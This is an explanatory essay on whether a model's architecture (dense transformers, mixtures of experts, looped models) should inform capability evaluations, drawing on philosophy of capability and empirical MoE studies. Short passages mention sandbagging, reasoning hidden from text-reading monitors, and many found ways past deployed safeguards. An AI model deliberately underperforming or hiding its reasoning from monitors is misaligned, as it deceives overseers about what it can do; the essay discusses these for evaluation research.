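# Whether a neural model's architecture should inform the evaluation of its capabilities

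## What is a model's architecture, and what is a capability?

A neural network is a program that learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Its architecture is the plan its developers fix before training, which sets how many layers the network has, how they connect, and what route data takes through them. Its capabilities are what it can do after training, such as adding numbers, writing software or helping with a cyberattack. Developers and governments want to know a model's capabilities before it reaches the public, and they mostly find out by setting it tasks and counting its successes. They could also examine its architecture, but what this would add to the test results is an open question. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from an industry body, describes how developers identify in advance certain capabilities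 that would pose intolerable risk without safeguards, such as giving people with basic training substantial help in making biological weapons. If developers misjudge what a model can do, they may release it without the safeguards it needs.

### How a transformer produces text

Most leading general-purpose models share one architecture, the transformer, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the field. A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks, or layers. Each block has two main parts. Attention mixes information between positions, so the vector for "it" can include information from the vector for the noun that "it" refers to. A feed-forward network then works on each position separately. For *Towards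 Looped Models Done Right*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained small models to compare designs. In these models, each vector has 1,536 numbers, which the feed-forward network maps to 4,352 units and back to 1,536 numbers. The smallest model has 28 blocks. After the last block, the network gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and a sampling rule outside the network picks one token based on the scores.

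That whole process is a forward pass, and it produces one token. To get the next, the software adds the chosen token to the text and runs the network again, so an answer of a few hundred words takes several hundred passes. The stack of blocks limits how many successive steps a single pass can compute. Reasoning models get around this limit with a chain of thought, in which they write out intermediate steps as ordinary tokens that later passes take as input. In a September 2026 example from Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, a model is asked for two numbers whose sum is 10 and whose product is 21. It first tries 5 and 5, finds that the product is 25, and then tries 3 and 7. The failed attempt stays in the text, where the next attempt can build on it and a person can read it. Raschka cautions that the written trace may not describe everything that happens inside the network.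 Researchers use the term "opaque serial depth" for how long a chain of steps a model can compute without putting anything into readable text, and this depth depends on the architecture.

A standard transformer is dense, meaning it uses all its parameters (the numbers it learned in training) for every token. Adding parameters therefore increases the computation needed for each token.

A mixture of experts (MoE) replaces the single feed-forward network in a block with many, called experts, and adds a router, a small learned function that sends each token to a few of them. The model therefore has more total parameters than active parameters, which are the ones it uses for a given token. In one of the comparisons by Huang and colleagues, the router sends each token to two experts, and the models have 8 billion total parameters but only 0.8 billion active ones.

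A looped transformer passes its vectors through the same blocks more than once before it outputs a token. Raschka's example is Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open-weight model from July 2026 that runs through its 22 blocks twice, for 44 block applications. The second pass takes about as much computation as 22 more blocks would, but needs no additional weights. *Looped World Models* (2026) traces the idea to the Universal Transformer of 2019, in which the number of passes could vary with the input. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) points out that the same blocks may carry out different operations in each pass.

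### Three meanings of "internals"

Looking inside a model can mean examining its architecture, its weights and activations, or its harness. The architecture is the plan of the network, which exists before training. Training sets the weights, and each run of the trained network produces activations, the values its units take on for a particular input. Researchers can inspect weights and activations only after training and only with access to the model. These also provide different information from the architecture, because two networks with the same architecture can end up with very different skills if they are trained on different data. The harness is the software around the model that supplies tools, memory and a loop of actions, and a developer can change it after release without changing the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes models from systems, giving GPT-5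 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which combines several models with a chat interface, content filters and web access.

The boundary between a model and its surroundings is partly a convention. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, identify a language model by its architecture and parameters alone. They treat everything else, even how the software splits text into tokens, as background conditions of a test. They make an exception for elaborate software that chains many model calls together, which they would count as a change of architecture and so as a new model. Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, a review from philosophy, psychology and computer science, distinguish the general technique ("transformers"), a particular trained system, a trained system with tools, and a whole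 made of several systems and people. They also observe that many products sold as one model route queries among several trained models. This differs from the routing in a mixture of experts, which happens inside one network.

These distinctions matter when evidence about an architecture seems to conflict with evidence about a trained system. The claims "transformers cannot do this in one pass" and "this product solved 80 per cent of the problems" can both be true, because the product is one trained system in one harness and may have written pages of intermediate text before answering.

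### Capability, propensity, evaluation and elicitation

A capability is what a system can do under suitable conditions. Harding and Sharadin say more precisely that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks because they do not assume that models are agents. Their example is Kevin, who can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. One correct verdict may be luck, so a fair test gives him a range of vases. If he fails in a badly lit room, he has not lost the ability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) also distinguishes having a capability from showing it.

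A capability evaluation is a test or set of tests meant to establish what a subject can do, such as handing Kevin the vases and marking his answers. Elicitation means bringing out the best performance he can give, here by turning up the lamp, giving him more time and letting him feel the glaze. If Kevin calls every doubtful vase genuine because he hates to disappoint owners, that is a propensity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally describes a capability as what a subject can do and a propensity as what it tends to do.

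With language models, elicitation means worked examples in the prompt, a request to reason step by step, tools, or further training. Elicitation can change results a great deal. Harding and Sharadin cite a case in which splitting the input into tokens differently markedly improved scores on a set of abstract puzzles. A low score is therefore ambiguous, and the Frontier Model Forum advises developers to check whether it reflects a real limit, a refusal to answer, or "sandbagging", which is deliberate underperformance by the model. The harness can also affect results. Raschka notes that developers tend to train a model with one main harness in mind. Testing every model in the same neutral harness is therefore fairer, but it may still understate what some of them can do.

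Capability and propensity also behave differently as quantities. In the standard statistical model of test results, a system with ability θ succeeds on an item of difficulty *b* with probability

P = σ(*a*(θ − *b*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

and *a* sets how sharply success rises around *b*. More ability never hurts. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, argue that this shape is wrong for propensities, where too much can do as much damage as too little. They multiply two such curves, one rising and one falling:

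P = *A* · σ(*a*(θ − *b*ₗ)) · σ(*a*(*b*ᵤ − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, *b*ₗ and *b*ᵤ are the lower and upper edges of the band that suits the task, and *A* scales the peak to 1. One test item from Romero-Alvarado and colleagues offers a choice of 10 dollars for certain, a one in two chance of 30 dollars, or a one in a hundred chance of 500 dollars. On average these are worth 10, 15 and 5 dollars. A reckless system takes the third offer and an over-cautious one takes the first. Both get less on average than the second offer would give them, though either may be able to do the multiplication. The researchers predicted behaviour better from capabilities and propensities together than from either alone. They deliberately made the tasks easy to keep lack of skill from affecting the results, so the size of the gain may not be the same on hard tasks.

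### One question or three

"Should architecture inform the evaluation of capabilities?" runs together three questions that may well have different answers.

Tests have an obvious advantage for finding out what a model can do now, because the model exists and anyone with access can try it, but they can still mislead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release results often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice, because the tests leave out much of the complexity of real tasks.

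Developers know a model's planned architecture and size before training begins, which can help them forecast its capabilities before there is a model to test. In industry, the Frontier Model Forum already counts planned increases in model size among the factors that affect when to test. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from training after the main run and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from size alone. A forecast based on planned architecture and size would miss much of this improvement.

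A model can carry risks that its score does not show. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst a model could do. It cites a competition in which participants found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI systems already in use. Architecture might help here in a way that has little to do with skill, for instance by affecting how much of a model's reasoning appears as text that a monitor can read. People publicly disputed whether it had this effect in GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model that press reports described as looped.

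### Two positions

On one view, a model's capabilities should be judged only by its measured performance. A dense model, a mixture of experts and a looped transformer may all pass the same test, and people who use them, whether for good or harmful purposes, encounter only the output. Architecture is also only one of several factors that affect performance. Raschka thinks it highly likely that Astra is a looped transformer, which OpenAI has not confirmed, but he attributes the model's strength mainly to better training recipes and data. People who hold this view can still find existing tests inadequate. They would respond to a misleading score by designing a better test, because they think testing a model is more informative than theorizing about what its architecture can or cannot do.

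The opposing view is that tests sample only a small number of situations, and that knowing the mechanism helps us predict what a system will do in the rest. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks the answer up in a table of past measurements and gets 83 per cent of a test right. The other computes it from the law of gravity, ignoring air friction, and gets 76 per cent. But the first program has no answer for a time that is not in its table, and anyone who knew how the two programs worked could have predicted that. A defender of testing can reply, as Chen and colleagues grant, that a test with new times would have exposed this failure just as well. The disagreement is then about whether testers can be relied on to think of the right new cases. The example gives less support for considering architecture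 in particular than it seems to, because the internals that Chen and colleagues discuss are mostly what a system has learned. After training, the same architecture might hold something close to a table or something close to a formula. Architecture limits what training can produce, and may make some solutions easier to learn than others, but it is weaker evidence than the finished mechanism.

### Four ways to compare the evidence

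Researchers have four main methods for finding out how much design tells them, and each has its own blind spot.

In a matched experiment, researchers train two designs on the same data with equal resources so that they can attribute a difference in results to the design. Huang and colleagues, for instance, compare two looped models that each store 28 blocks and perform 112 block applications. One runs its full stack of 28 blocks four times. The other runs 8 blocks once, loops 12 middle blocks eight times, and finishes with 8 more. Researchers still have to define "equal", because a looped model can match an ordinary one in stored parameters or in depth but not in both. The experiment therefore includes two ordinary models for reference, one with 28 blocks and one with 112. Matched experiments are expensive, so most use models far smaller than the leading ones.

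A proof about an architecture leaves the weights unspecified. It may show that no choice of weights could solve a certain kind of problem in one forward pass. That limit applies to every model with the architecture, however developers train it, as long as the proof's assumptions fit the real model. A proof may instead show that some choice of weights could solve the problem, but training might never find those weights.

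To run a regression, researchers collect scores for many existing models, along with features such as parameter count, depth and amount of training data, and fit a formula that relates the features to the scores. The method covers real models at full size. But developers choose those features together, so their effects are hard to separate, and companies keep many of the details secret.

The last method ignores the model's design. It predicts performance on one task from the model's scores on others, or a later model's scores from the trend in earlier models' scores. Developers already use a similar method when they compare a new model's benchmark results with those of a model they have judged safe. In doing so, they assume that general scores correlate with dangerous skills that nobody tested directly. A new kind of architecture is one thing that could make this assumption false.

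## Is a capability anything more than what a system can do?

Forecasting from test scores alone makes most sense if a capability is nothing more than success at tasks. Legg and Hutter (2007) take a view of this kind in *Universal Intelligence*. They surveyed definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and reduced them to one, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then wrote this definition as a formula that applies to any agent, whether a person, an animal or a program.

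### Scoring an agent from outside

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

The agent π is whatever picks the next action, given everything that has happened so far. The environment μ responds to each action with an observation and a reward. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed 50-cent coins will land heads, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. Always guessing one head is the best strategy if the coins are fair, but if they are heavily biased, an agent that notices this and changes its guess will do better.

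E contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. There are infinitely many of these, so they cannot all count equally. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. The weighting favours agents that try simple explanations first. For example, most people expect 10 to follow 2, 4, 6, 8, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and gives 58 next. Legg and Hutter regard the preference for 10 as part of intelligence.

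IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because it plays one game superbly and is useless everywhere else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations, since that program learns at least a little in almost any environment.

The formula has no term for how the agent works. It cannot serve as a practical test, because no program can compute K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) names this as its major downside, and Legg and Hutter call the formula a definition and leave the test to later work. The ranking of agents can also depend on the programming language used to measure description length. The formula is still used as a theoretical yardstick, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats progress in AI as a rise in an agent's hypothetical Legg-Hutter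 score.

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a more practical aim in *Levels of AGI* (2023), which grades systems on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI). One of their principles is to "focus on capabilities, not processes". They care about what a system can accomplish, so it need not think like a person or be conscious to count as AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes the scheme as separating how well a system performs from how many kinds of task it can handle, with autonomy as a third axis. Performance runs from "emerging" through "competent", "expert" and "virtuoso" to "superhuman", and Morris and colleagues tie these levels to percentiles of human performance. They list requirements for future benchmarks but do not supply a set of tests that someone could run. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) builds on the levels and finds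 it still unclear how to tell how far AI systems are from matching human abilities.

Nothing in either scheme forbids an evaluator to look inside a system. But whatever the evaluator finds there cannot change the score.

### Wanting, described from behaviour

Goals seem harder to judge from outside than skills, since we usually think of a goal as something in the mind. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (So8res, 2023) argues that we can still describe goals from behaviour. We wouldn't say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but if one spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, we would naturally talk about its goals, even if we had no idea how it worked. Soares says that an AI "wants" an outcome in this behavioural sense if it brings the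 outcome about from many different starting points and despite many obstacles.

Soares uses the definition to connect skill with goal pursuit. A long engineering project involves surprises that nobody can list in advance. To finish it, a system has to find out what has gone wrong, work around it and get back on course, which is close to what the definition describes. Soares calls the point almost tautological. MIRI likewise argues that, for superintelligent AI, solving problems over a long time horizon is essentially the same as goal-oriented behaviour.

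If this is right, an evaluator who measures success on long tasks is already measuring a kind of goal pursuit and doesn't need to find a goal in the weights. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post agreed that more powerful systems are more likely to want things in this sense, but thought Soares had overstated the link with long tasks. One of Soares's examples was a series of books with a lot of foreshadowing. The commenter pointed out that a writer, human or AI, can decide what will happen and then put in the hints, which takes much less steering than the example suggests.

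Whether the behavioural definition applies also depends on what counts as the system. A language model that answers a single question about how to get around an obstacle is not pursuing anything. If a harness repeatedly prompts the model for the next step, carries it out and reports the result, the combined system may keep returning to its target in the way Soares describes. A claim about what "the AI" wants may therefore be true of the combined system but not of the model alone.

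### Block's lookup table

In "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued against judging intelligence by behaviour. He targeted the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to work out whether it is a person. Block imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation short enough to fit into the test. When the judge types something, their machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and replies with the next line. The machine would do as well as an intelligent person just by looking up its replies. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the process that produces it.

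Such a table would need far more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe, which contains roughly 10^80. Suppose the judge asks one question of 100 tokens, and at each point only 10 tokens could sensibly come next, a low estimate given that language models have vocabularies of tens of thousands of tokens. There are then 10^100 possible questions, and each needs an entry. A table with one entry per atom would cover one question in 10^20. If the judge asks a second question of the same length, the number of possible exchanges rises to 10^200.

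Real models are far smaller than this. A model with a trillion parameters, at 16 bits each, stores 1.6 × 10^13 bits. Even if each answer took only one bit, the model could store answers to only about one in 6 × 10^86 of the single questions. If testers write new questions after training ends, choose them at random from the whole range, and find that the model answers most of them correctly, it cannot be doing so by looking up whole questions.

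But this reply works only if the questions are new and varied. A table needs only 1,000 entries to pass a published test of 1,000 questions. Because people ask some questions far more often than others, a table of answers to common questions could also do well in everyday use and still fail on unusual ones. In practice, then, Block's worry is that a model has memorized the test, which can happen with any benchmark whose answers are in the training data.

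Legg and Hutter reply more bluntly. They accept that Block's machine challenges their measure, as it does any test of external behaviour, but say they do not care whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table if it succeeds across a huge range of environments. This does not fully answer Block. He was asking what the word "intelligent" means, and a machine that nobody could build is as good an example for that purpose as any other. But an evaluator wants to know what a system will do, and for that Legg and Hutter's answer is reasonable as long as the "huge range" includes the situations the system will meet.

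No evaluator can test all of those, so this part of Block's objection still holds. Two systems may have equal scores and still behave differently on untested cases. In the number sequence above, a system that computes 2k and one that computes the longer formula both score four out of four on 2, 4, 6, 8, but they give different fifth numbers.

More testing is more likely to reveal such differences, but it can still miss rare ones. A system that fails on 1 per cent of cases has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 new, randomly chosen tests in a row (0.99^300), while one that fails on one case in 10,000 has a 97 per cent chance. In an application that handles a million requests a day, the second system would fail about a hundred times a day. These figures assume that the tests come from the same mix of situations as real use, which is often untrue.

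### Success if it "tried"

If a capability covers more than the cases in a test, it cannot be the same thing as a score. Harding and Sharadin propose that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They adapt this idea from older philosophical work on human abilities and call it a conditional analysis, because it concerns what would happen under certain conditions. On this account, a model can have a capability that nobody has tested, just as Kevin could tell real Ming vases from forgeries before anyone showed him one.

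To use the definition, we have to put a number on "reliably". *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets a threshold for the probability that a model solves a given problem, to separate a stable capability from lucky guesses. A model that solves a problem 2 per cent of the time has an 87 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. That success rate would be poor for a medical adviser, who has to be right the first time, but it may be enough for an attacker who is trying to break into a computer system and can see at once which attempt has worked. The right threshold therefore depends on how serious a failure is and how easily the user can spot a success.

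An evaluator also has to decide which cases belong together. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance across groups of test items with similar conditions. A benchmark is not necessarily such a group, since it may mix very different items. A single wrong answer is weak evidence that a system lacks a capability, because the question may have been ambiguous or the marking software may have misread the answer.

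"Tried" is the hardest part to define. If an evaluator can attribute every failure to the model's not having tried, no result could show that a capability is missing. So the evaluator has to say beforehand what counts as trying, for example a certain prompt, number of reasoning tokens and amount of further training. The amount of further training is difficult to set. A brighter lamp lets Kevin show a skill he already has, but a year's course in Chinese porcelain might give him a new one. Similarly, a few dozen training examples may teach a model only the format of the answers, while a million may teach it the subject, and there is no obvious point at which one becomes the other.

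In the 1960s, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, what the speaker actually says, which also depends on memory, attention and tiredness. Similarly, someone who knows how to do long multiplication may fail to multiply two ten-digit numbers in her head but succeed on paper, even though her competence is the same both times. A language model that gets the product wrong when it must answer immediately, but right when it can write out the steps, looks like a similar case.

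But competence is not quite what Harding and Sharadin mean by a capability. On a conditional account, a table that correctly lists the product of every pair of three-digit numbers, with 810,000 entries, can multiply three-digit numbers. It still lacks competence in Chomsky's sense, because it has no method of multiplication. Claims about competence concern what produces the answers, so evidence from inside a model bears on them directly.

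### What success implies about the inside

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, whatever its architecture or training. This limits how independent a system's internals can be of its behaviour, even though a table and a method can give the same answers.

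The proof requires an environment with a finite number of states and rules that never change. The agent must always be able to see which state it is in, have at least two actions, and be able to get from any state to any other. Here, a world model is an estimate of P, the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state.

The agent receives goals that may consist of several steps or offer alternatives. In one example, a maintenance robot has to repair a machine through a series of actions, or else find an engineer and report the fault. The depth *n* of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. Richens and colleagues assume that, for every goal up to depth *n*,

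probability that the agent succeeds ≥ (1 − δ) × probability that the best possible agent succeeds

where δ is the agent's maximum failure rate relative to the best possible agent. An agent can meet this condition and still fail often, as long as the goals are so hard that any agent would. The theorem is that anyone who can observe the agent's choices can work out an estimate P̂ of each probability P, with an error of at most

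|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

The method works by offering the agent choices. Suppose someone wants to know how often a sticky door opens when a robot pushes it. They let the robot choose between going left, where it succeeds if the door opens more than 10 times in 50 pushes, and going right, where it succeeds if the door opens 10 times or fewer. A competent robot chooses the more likely alternative, so its first move shows whether the door will probably open more than 10 times. The questioner then repeats the offer with 11, 12 and so on. The number at which the robot switches from left to right, divided by 50, is an estimate of the probability that the door opens. The questioner doesn't need to look at the robot's weights or know what kind of network it has.

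The guarantee gets stronger as the agent handles deeper goals. If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, estimates from an agent that can handle goals of depth 51 are off by at most 0.11. At depth 501 the limit falls to 0.03. At depth 1 the formula gives no limit, and Richens and colleagues prove separately that an agent concerned only with the immediate results of its actions need not learn a world model. The guarantee is also weak for rare events, which is a serious gap for anyone worried about rare accidents. If P is 0.001, the permitted error at depth 51 is nearly 0.007, about seven times the probability itself, so an agent could satisfy the condition and have learned almost nothing about that event.

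Real agents are unlikely to be competent at every goal, so Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents that break this assumption. They trained agents on varying amounts of experience in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, but the researchers could still recover the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This is encouraging, but an environment with 20 states is tiny compared with the situations in which a language model works. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) starts from uneven ability. It examines how accurate an agent's model of one particular transition between states must be if the agent does well on short goals involving that transition.

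The theorem does not refute Block's argument. Richens and colleagues define an agent as a rule that gives an action for every history and goal, and a gigantic table could store such a rule. If the table met the competence condition, a questioner could extract a world model from it in the same way. So the theorem shows that someone could recover a world model from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues say that it does not show whether the agent uses that information to plan. They also leave open what happens when an agent can see only part of its environment, as is normal outside games and simulations.

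Even perfect performance does not fully show what a system knows. Richens and colleagues describe an environment with two features that vary together because one causes the other. An agent can perform optimally on every goal there without having learned which is the cause, since either direction would give the same probabilities. Two optimal agents would therefore be equally successful in that environment, but might behave quite differently if it changed so that the features no longer varied together.

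### What an evaluator can do with the design

Legg and Hutter reject any role for design in the score itself, but they use it to predict scores. They point out that their table-keeping program, which has no record of its own previous action, must do badly in an environment that rewards an agent for doing the opposite of what it did last time. A program with a longer record would do well. In another environment, an agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then get a much larger one for sliding down. A program that considers only the next reward will stay at the bottom, apart from the occasional random move. Legg and Hutter could predict these results without running the programs. An evaluator who accepts their definition can likewise use a model's architecture to decide which tests are most likely to expose a weakness, and then judge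 its capabilities by the results. The principle "focus on capabilities, not processes" also allows this, because it restricts what may count towards a level, not how evaluators choose the tests.

Anyone who judges a system's goal pursuit from its behaviour needs to know, above all, which parts make up the system. If a company tests a model alone and then sells it inside a harness that lets it act for days, the company has tested the wrong system, however careful the test was.

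In the case of Block's table, the useful architectural fact is size. The number of parameters, which the earlier calculation used, limits how much of a test any model could have memorized. For a mixture of experts, this means the total parameters, not just the active ones, because an expert that the router seldom uses can still store an answer. The limit is high, however. A trillion parameters could easily hold every public benchmark, so evaluators still need new questions.

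Harding and Sharadin's account gives architecture a larger role, because an evaluator has to know what would count as a fair attempt. If a looped model can vary its number of passes, a test that allows it only one may understate what it can do. Once a model has reliably solved new problems of some kind, no argument from its architecture can show that it can't solve them. A failure is more ambiguous, and knowing the architecture can help explain it. If a proof rules out solving the problem in a single forward pass, the evaluator should repeat the test and let the model write out intermediate steps.

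The world-model theorem can be applied without knowing an agent's design, which makes it attractive to outside evaluators who cannot see a company's weights. Design matters more for how an agent uses what it has learned, which the theorem leaves open. Some agents have a separate component that predicts the next state, and an evaluator can check its predictions against reality and see whether the agent uses it before acting. Most language models have no such component. Researchers can train a second, smaller program, called a probe, to read a model's predictions from its activations, but Richens and colleagues warn that it may be unclear whether the world model is in the agent, in the probe, or partly in each.

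## What does routing among sub-networks change in a model's abilities?

The total parameters of a mixture of experts limit how much of a test it could have memorized, but they may not help it with problems whose answers it could not have memorized. Researchers who train mixtures of experts and dense models for comparison mostly find that extra experts improve factual recall more reliably than mathematics or programming. Whether the mixture of experts outperforms the dense model depends on what the researchers hold equal between the two.

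### From router to output

Each MoE layer has its own router, which handles one token at a time. In the common design that Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, use for their experiments, the router multiplies the token's vector *x* by a learned matrix to get a score *s* for every expert. The layer keeps the *k* experts with the highest scores, converts those scores into weights that add up to 1, and sums the experts' outputs using the weights:

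y = Σ gᵢ · FFNᵢ(x), where gᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / Σ e^(sⱼ), with both sums over the *k* chosen experts

FFNᵢ is expert *i*, a small feed-forward network. Suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 2, 1, 0.5 and −1, and *k* is 2. The layer runs only the experts with scores of 2 and 1, which get weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If their outputs are (4, 0) and (0, 2), the layer's output is (2.92, 0.54). The next token may go to the other two experts. The following layer has its own router and experts.

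Left alone, this process tends to go wrong in training. An expert that happens to receive many tokens early on improves faster, so the router sends it still more, and other experts learn almost nothing. Developers therefore add a penalty for uneven use. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, give the standard form:

α · M · Σ fᵢpᵢ

M is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens sent to expert *i*, pᵢ is the average probability the router assigns it, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Before multiplying by α, perfectly even use of four experts, with one expert per token, gives 4 × 4 × (¼ × ¼) = 1. If the router sends every token to the same expert with full confidence, the result is 4.

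Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from Mistral, has eight experts in each layer and uses two for each token. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) gives it 47 billion parameters in total, of which about 13 billion are active for each token. The other 34 billion are in the six unused experts, so each expert has about 5.7 billion parameters across all the layers, and the parts that every token uses, such as attention, have fewer than 2 billion. Some newer models leave a larger share of their experts idle. According to *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026), Qwen3 uses 8 of 128 experts in a layer, and GLM-4.7-Flash uses 4 of 64, though its experts are twice as wide. The idle share, which researchers call the model's sparsity, is 75 per cent in Mixtral and almost 94 per cent in both newer models.

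### What counts as a fair comparison

Researchers can compare a mixture-of-experts model with a dense model that matches it in active parameters, total parameters, or training compute.

If a mixture of experts and a dense model have equal active parameters, they do about the same amount of computation per token, but the mixture of experts stores many more parameters. In one series of models in *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), 133 million parameters outside the token embeddings are active in every version, while the total reaches 6.4 billion. If total parameters are equal, the two models need about the same memory, but the dense one does far more computation per token.

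Training compute depends on the amount of data as well. A common estimate is

C ≈ 6 · Nₐ · D

where C is the number of arithmetic operations in training, Nₐ is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A budget of 6 × 10²⁰ operations can train a model with 1 billion active parameters on 100 billion tokens, or one with half as many active parameters on 200 billion. A sparser model can therefore see more text for the same cost.

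Ternovtsii and Bilak's results show how much the choice of dense model for comparison matters. They measured perplexity, where a score of 34 means that a model is as uncertain about the next token, on average, as if it had to guess among 34 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. One of their mixtures of experts reached 33.93. A dense model that did the same amount of computation per token was slightly worse, at 34.49. A dense model with the same total of 84.7 million parameters was much better, at 29.36, but its feed-forward networks did about 93 times as much computation per token.

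Other comparisons at about equal active compute favour routing more clearly. In *Mixture of Wide Experts*, Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) trained 19-layer models on 10 billion tokens and got perplexities of about 9 for a standard mixture of experts and 12 for a dense model. The mixture of experts did about 3 per cent more computation per token, but stored 364 million parameters to the dense model's 104 million. In *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026), a model using 8 of 64 experts, with 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters active, had a perplexity more than 2 points lower than a dense model with the same number of active parameters.

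Someone running a model on a laptop may care most about memory, and so about total parameters. A company answering millions of requests has more reason to care about computation per token, and a developer planning a new model has to work within a training budget.

Even giving the total and the sparsity together does not fix the amount of computation. *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) uses these approximations:

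total ≈ l·d²·(4 + 3n/g) and active ≈ l·d²·(4 + 3k/g)

Here *l* is the number of layers, *d* is the length of the token's vector, *n* is the number of experts per layer and *k* is the number in use. A larger *g* means narrower experts. The 4 stands for attention, which is always active. If *g* = 2 and one of 8 experts is in use, 34 per cent of the parameters are active (5.5/16). With 8 of 64 in use, the sparsity is the same, but only 16 per cent are active (16/100). Two such models could have equal totals and equal sparsity, yet one would do about twice as much computation per token. The same paper reports that performance falls as the number of experts rises under these constraints.

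### Facts and multi-step problems

In *Mixture of Parrots*, Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) tested memory and reasoning separately with two artificial tasks. For the memory task, they trained small models on phone books with 100,000 to 3 million entries, each pairing a five-letter name with an eight-digit number, and recorded the largest book each model could recall with at least 90 per cent accuracy. Mixtures of experts did as well as dense models with the same total parameters, even with only 2 of 64 experts in use. One with 42 million active parameters outperformed a dense model with ten times as many. For the reasoning task, the models had to find the shortest path between two points in an unfamiliar network of 50 points. Adding experts helped little on this task, and accuracy depended mainly on active parameters.

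Jelassi and colleagues also proved a version of this result for models with a single layer. Suppose the input lists the connections in a graph, and the model has to decide whether a two-step path joins two given points. Attention must put all the relevant information into one vector before any expert can process it. If the vector is too short, information is lost, and no number of experts can recover it. A dense model whose vector has one number for each point in the graph can solve the problem. To memorize *n* random examples, though, a mixture of experts needs only about √(*nm*) active parameters, where *m* is the length of the vector, while a dense model needs about *n*. With a million examples and *m* = 100, that is 10,000 parameters compared with a million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Real models have dozens of layers, so the proof suggests an explanation for their behaviour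 but does not establish it.

The pattern also appeared when Jelassi and colleagues trained 20-layer language models on about 65 billion tokens of ordinary text or mathematics. Mixtures of experts roughly matched dense models with the same total parameters on factual questions, but did worse on mathematics and commonsense benchmarks. Their accuracy also dropped more from mathematics problems in the training data to new ones, at least in models above 159 million parameters, which suggests that they had memorized more. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) likewise reports that mixtures of experts overfit more to repeated data.

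When Jelassi and colleagues compared models with equal perplexity instead of equal size, the mixtures of experts were better on facts and about as good as the dense models on reasoning, so the results above do not mean that routing damages reasoning. The mixtures of experts needed fewer active parameters than the dense models, though sometimes many more in total.

Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, held training compute fixed and varied both size and sparsity. They measured loss, a score for errors in predicting the next token, of which perplexity is another expression. At every budget they tried, sparser models reached lower loss, and the best models had more total parameters and fewer active ones. They summarized the relationship in a formula:

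L = a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1 − S)^λ + d/((1 − S)^δ · N^γ) + e

N is total parameters, D is training tokens, S is sparsity, and the remaining letters are constants fitted to the results. The fourth term lets the effect of sparsity depend on model size. This matters when memory limits N, because a small, very sparse model may have too few active parameters. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) fitted the formula to new training runs and again found that sparser models had lower loss at all five of its budgets.

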